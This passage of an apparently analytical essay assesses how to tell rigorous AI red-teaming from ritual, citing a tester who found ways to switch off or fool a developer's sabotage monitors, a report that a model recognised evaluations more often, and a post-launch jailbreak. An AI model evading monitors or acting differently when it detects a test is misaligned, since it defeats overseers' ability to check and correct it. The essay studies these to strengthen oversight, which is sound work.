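| Share of flaws caught | No figure in the card's summary | A guess only: Rein suspected that at least 5 to 20 basic flaws existed | Not disclosed |
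| Consequences set in advance | Partly: Anthropic has risk thresholds, and outside results contribute to launch decisions | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Adverse results and retests published | Adverse results published, including 11 possible breaks | Partly: METR published the flaws and noted some repairs, with retests not disclosed | Not disclosed: the paper describes the design and leaves the results to a talk |

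Rein's exercise is the clearest case of adversarial pressure, even though several of its entries in the table are blank. He found several ways to switch off or fool the monitors, at least one on nearly his first try. Anthropic fixed one bug within 24 hours of discovery. Rein concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but would miss others. According to METR, none of the findings severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

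Severe findings show directly that the testers could find severe flaws. The signs for scope, effort and pay matter most when a report is clean or nearly clean, because readers have nothing else to judge the testers by. The signs for consequences and publication matter whatever the testers find, because even a successful attack puts no pressure on anyone if the developer ignores it.

Adding up the signs and publishing a score would be a mistake, because a developer could do well on six of them and still be holding a ritual if the missing one is a willingness to act on the findings. NIST's pilot was open to far more kinds of people than the other two exercises, but Kennedy and colleagues' paper does not show whether it changed anything at the companies whose models it tested. Participants were also asked to produce as many violations as they could, which rewards quantity, and a violation such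 as revealing a spoiler does little harm.

### Why "not disclosed" is a separate answer

A public account may leave a blank because the information is sensitive, the writer didn't think of it, or it appears in another document. When METR first described Rein's work in March, it reported little more than that he had found several new vulnerabilities and written a 26-page report. It added detailed findings in May. A reader who filled in the table in March would have had to leave out nearly everything that made the exercise impressive, although the exercise itself was the same.

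Missing information is stronger evidence of a ritual when serious exercises usually disclose it. Suppose half of all exercises are rituals, and that 40% of serious exercises publish their retests while 10% of rituals do. An exercise with no published retest then has a 60% chance of being a ritual, up from 50%. If a common standard led 95% of serious exercises to publish, and rituals stayed at 10%, that chance would rise to about 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reporting standard would be valuable even if dishonest companies ignored it, since readers could infer more from their failure to publish.

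Until such a standard exists, readers can ask a developer for the testers' hours if the system card leaves them out. The developer may supply them, but if it refuses to give even a rough number and offers no reason, the refusal is better evidence of a problem than the omission was.

### When the signs become targets

A determined developer could show all seven signs and still run a worthless test, much as happened in payment-card testing. The developer could hire an outside team through an industry body, pay for 80 hours of familiar prompts and offer a large reward for a nearly impossible flaw. It could list a few harmless exclusions, have someone plant ten obvious flaws and promise to delay the launch only for a finding so extreme that no one expected it. Then it could publish three minor findings with successful retests.

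*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could "devolve into a checkbox exercise" and lists this among its most urgent challenges. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning by Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit". Wood and Duggan argued that if people treat it as one, they may share less about possible vulnerabilities. This is perhaps the more serious danger, because engineers who expect a bad mark for every flaw have a reason to steer testers away from weak spots. A list of signs could therefore make a previously honest exercise worse.

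To reduce that danger, a regulator could judge how a company searches for flaws and responds to them, and never penalise it for the number it finds. It also helps that some signs are harder to fake than others. A developer can write a list of exclusions alone in an hour, but to fake independence or a catch rate it needs the cooperation of outsiders who would risk their own reputations. Signs that depend on someone else deserve more weight.

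Random rechecks would further raise the cost of cheating. Suppose a weak test saves a developer $2 million, a regulator rechecks one release in ten, and a recheck exposes a weak test half the time. The chance of exposure is 5%, so cheating pays unless getting caught costs the developer more than $40 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be enough for a company with $10 billion in revenue, if a weak test counted as a breach. Since only a few companies build the largest models, a regulator could also recheck every major release, which would lower the necessary penalty to $4 million.

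Someone has to do the rechecks and punish bad testers as well as bad developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The paper also proposes protecting audit criteria against gaming. A regulator could do this for red teaming by publishing the seven signs but keeping the prompts and seeded flaws for each recheck secret.

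Keeping a recheck secret from the company may not be enough, because the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Mowshowitz notes that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. The recheck would be more convincing the more closely it resembled ordinary use.

Changing testers is a cheaper defence. New testers bring different methods and have less reason to protect a long relationship. EU banks that use their own staff for threat-led tests must hire an outside firm for at least every third test. But new testers know less about the systems they test. Rein observed that many of the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring were easy to guess, but many others were far from obvious without technical knowledge of the company's systems. Replacing the whole team every year would lose that knowledge. A developer could instead replace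 half the team each time, or have the old team brief the new one after its first independent attempt.

The remaining reply is to judge the exercise by what happens after release. Before Fable 5 launched, for example, 100,000 attempts in its public bounty had produced only two narrow jailbreaks, and 2,000 submissions to a private bounty had produced none. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique prompted the US government to impose export controls after the launch. By 1 July the model was back with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases".

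This does not make the earlier testing a ritual. Far more people could attack the model after its release, and even a test that catches 95% of serious flaws will miss some. One failure is too little evidence to tell bad testing from bad luck. Over several releases, though, outsiders could count the serious flaws found before and after each launch:

largest possible catch rate = flaws found before release ÷ (flaws found before + flaws found after)

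If testers found eight serious flaws and the public found two more within a year, the testers caught at most 80% of the serious flaws, because others may still be hidden.

Even this measure can mislead. A popular model attracts more attackers, so it will look worse. A developer could also improve its figure by rating later flaws as minor or by closing the accounts of people who look for them. The measure also comes too late to protect the first victims of a flaw, so it can help make the next test more rigorous but cannot replace the current one.
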